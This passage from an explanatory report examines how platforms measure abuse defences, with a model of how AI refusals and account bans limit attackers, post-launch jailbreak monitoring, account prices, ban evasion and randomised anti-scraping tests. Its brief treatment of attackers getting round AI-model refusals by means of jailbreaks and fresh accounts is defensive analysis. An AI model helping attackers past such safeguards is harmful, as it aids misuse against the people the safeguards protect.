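| Refusals only | 10 | 30 days | 50% |
| Refusals and bans, new account costs 3 hours | 14 | 34 days | 46% |
| Refusals and bans, new account costs 40 hours | 60 | 80 days | 16% |

If 5% of attackers would have succeeded without the model, the model raises their chance of success by 41 percentage points when accounts are cheap and by 11 when accounts are expensive.

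Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It counts only time, so it can miss attackers who spend money instead. For example, ten identities at $200 each would use $2,000 of a novice's $30,000 and hardly any working days. The model also assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few answers.

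### What to watch after launch

Clymer and colleagues propose keeping testers working after launch and fixing any serious weakness within a month. They chose a month arbitrarily, but in their simulation a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk above the acceptable limit.

One proposal is to run the ban evaluation only once for each set of identity checks. That seems too infrequent, because the market price of a new account can fall while the checks stay the same, as it did for Google accounts. A provider should repeat the evaluation whenever that price drops.

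Price is one of five measures worth following, and each has more than one explanation.

| Measure | Good sign | Less welcome explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Market price of the platform's accounts | It rises | More attackers want accounts |
| Survival time of abusive accounts | It falls | The platform catches only the clumsy ones |
| Time until banned people return | It lengthens | The platform no longer recognises them |
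| Abuse from accounts that had passed every check | It falls | The platform detects less of it |
| Newcomers' retention and appeals | More stay, fewer win appeals | Discouraged people left before the platform counted them |

Comparing account prices across platforms helps explain a price rise. According to the University of Cambridge, one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. If account prices in a country rise on all of them, SIM cards have probably become more expensive there. A rise on only one platform suggests that it has tightened its checks or that demand for its accounts has grown.

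Asking prices for established accounts are an unreliable guide to what buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 accounts on the marketplace Fameswap with a total asking price of $366.7 million, and 16 of the listings asked for more than $1 million each. The completed sales that disclosed an amount totalled only $1.16 million. A platform learns more by buying accounts itself. Three months after Google restricted numbers from internet phone services, Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 Google accounts. The carrier that had supplied the phone numbers for about 80% of the earlier accounts supplied them for only 12% of the new ones, and some merchants had switched to services the researchers had not seen before.

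Bought accounts also help a platform measure how long abusive accounts survive, because it can otherwise time only the ones it catches. Suppose it bans 100 spam accounts after two days each and misses 50 others. If a better detector finds those 50 on day 90, average survival rises from two days to about 31, although the defence has improved. Many abusive accounts may never be caught, and so never enter the average. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* found that platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts its researchers identified.

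The best figures on how fast banned people return come from Wikipedia. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 cases in which someone opened a new account after a ban and editors banned that account too. The median time to return was 4 days and 20 hours. The new account was typically active for 3.5 days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the old one. Most new accounts therefore disappeared too soon to become autoconfirmed, but 31.8% lasted longer than the account they replaced.

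Those figures leave out banned users whom editors never caught again and those who already had a spare account when they were banned. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders.

A platform can tell whether attackers have adapted by tracking both the number and the share of abusive posts that come from accounts that passed every check. Suppose a forum had 1,000 abusive posts a month before it introduced its rules, and 100 came from accounts that would have met them. Afterwards it has 250, of which 150 come from accounts that did meet them. Total abuse has fallen by 75%, but abuse from qualifying accounts has risen by half, and its share of the total has gone from 10% to 60%. Making newcomers wait longer would do little about those 150 posts if the accounts were stolen or prepared long in advance.

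### Why a fall in reported abuse can mislead

Abuse may fall on a platform because abusers have moved elsewhere. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), Reddit's bans of abusive communities reduced hate speech on Reddit. But after the bans of June 2015, so many people went to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, that its servers crashed. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that discussion of migration on Voat doesn't show which individuals moved, and that Voat was only one possible destination.

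A defence that pushes abuse elsewhere can still be worthwhile. An attacker who leaves a closed AI model for a weaker open one gets worse help, but a spammer who switches forums may do just as much harm there. Abuse can also move within a site, as when Wikipedia's trial sent unsuitable articles to the draft queue.

Abuse may also fall because users leave. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites research that found about 15% of affected users left permanently after Reddit's mass ban of communities in 2020, and about 20% of profiles became inactive after the 2015 bans. Counting abuse per active user is better than counting the total, but doesn't show whether the people who left were abusers or ordinary members.

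Reported abuse also falls when attackers hide better. Suppose 1,000 abusive accounts are active and a platform finds 500. It then introduces a daily limit, and the operators spread their posts over more accounts and longer periods. If the platform now finds only 200, reported abuse has fallen by 60%, even if the number of active abusive accounts has not fallen.

A strong trend can hide the effect of a defence that works. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compared 294 GitHub projects with what their earlier trends predicted. It found about 520 extra pull requests a week, or 27,000 over a year, after contributors took up AI tools. The merge rate for one-time contributors was also 18% lower than expected. A project that capped open pull requests during that year could have received more pull requests than before and still have benefited from the cap.

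### Control groups and staggered rollouts

A platform can avoid many of these errors by applying a rule to some accounts or communities and comparing them with others over the same period. Suppose a site introduces a 24-hour wait in 50 randomly chosen forums in January and in another 50 in April. By March, spam has fallen from 1,000 posts a week to 400 in the January group and from 1,000 to 700 in the April group. The April group didn't have the wait yet, so something else caused its fall. The wait's effect is therefore the difference between 700 and 400, a 43% reduction rather than the January group's full 60%. The site can test the wait again when the April group gets it.

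*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares maintainers who adopted GitHub Copilot's automatic code reviewer at different times with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. Two of its three measures of maintainers' workload increased after adoption. People also opened many more pull requests in the first month, so an early measurement could have reflected a burst of enthusiasm. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because maintainers who adopt a tool early may differ from those who wait.

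*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised test of a Meta system that chooses how to respond to suspicious accounts, such as by disabling them, ending their sessions or texting a code. Meta randomly assigned accounts that detectors had flagged as automated, half to the new system and half to the existing rules. On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, the new system reduced *scraping* (the automated copying of users' data) by 59% over two weeks. On Facebook the reduction was 4.5%.

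The gap between Instagram and Facebook is partly due to the rules the system replaced. Instagram's old rule either disabled an account or did nothing, while Facebook's was more sophisticated. The researchers also measured harm to honest users through days of activity and bug reports. Neither got significantly worse, but fewer than three accounts in 1,000 filed a bug report, so that measure could easily miss a problem.

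Randomising individual accounts can exaggerate a defence's effect when one actor runs many accounts, because the actor can shift work from restricted accounts to unrestricted ones. On Instagram, accounts under the old rules averaged 16,700 scraping requests, weighted by the data they returned, and accounts under the new system averaged 6,830. In the extreme case, this whole difference could come from scrapers moving work to accounts under the old rules. Both averages might then have been about 11,800 without the experiment, and the system would have stopped nothing. Some movement is plausible. A platform can reduce the problem by putting linked accounts in the same group, and can look for it by checking whether abuse rises in the control group once the test begins.

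A defence's effect can also fade. In another randomised test on Instagram, adding a warning that users had to acknowledge reduced scraping by 15%. About a month later, some scrapers resumed almost immediately after seeing it, and the system had cut its use of the warning from 13% of cases to 4%. A platform can detect such a decline by keeping a small control group after launch.

Wilson and colleagues also report results without a control group. When their system was driving people away from Instagram's mobile website, they changed it at once and compared one week with another. Days of activity there rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. The urgency was a good reason to skip the experiment, but the second week included the 4 July holiday, and other things may have changed too. Their finding that scraping fell by 24% in the month after the warning test also comes from a before-and-after comparison.

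Other platforms' claims are weaker still. GitHub published no figures for its pull request cap, and Reddit published none for its Reputation Filter. arXiv imposed its cap on everyone at once, so it has no comparison group. Anthropic's stronger checks may explain why its September report contained only one case involving its most capable models, but Anthropic may also have missed other cases or chosen not to describe them.
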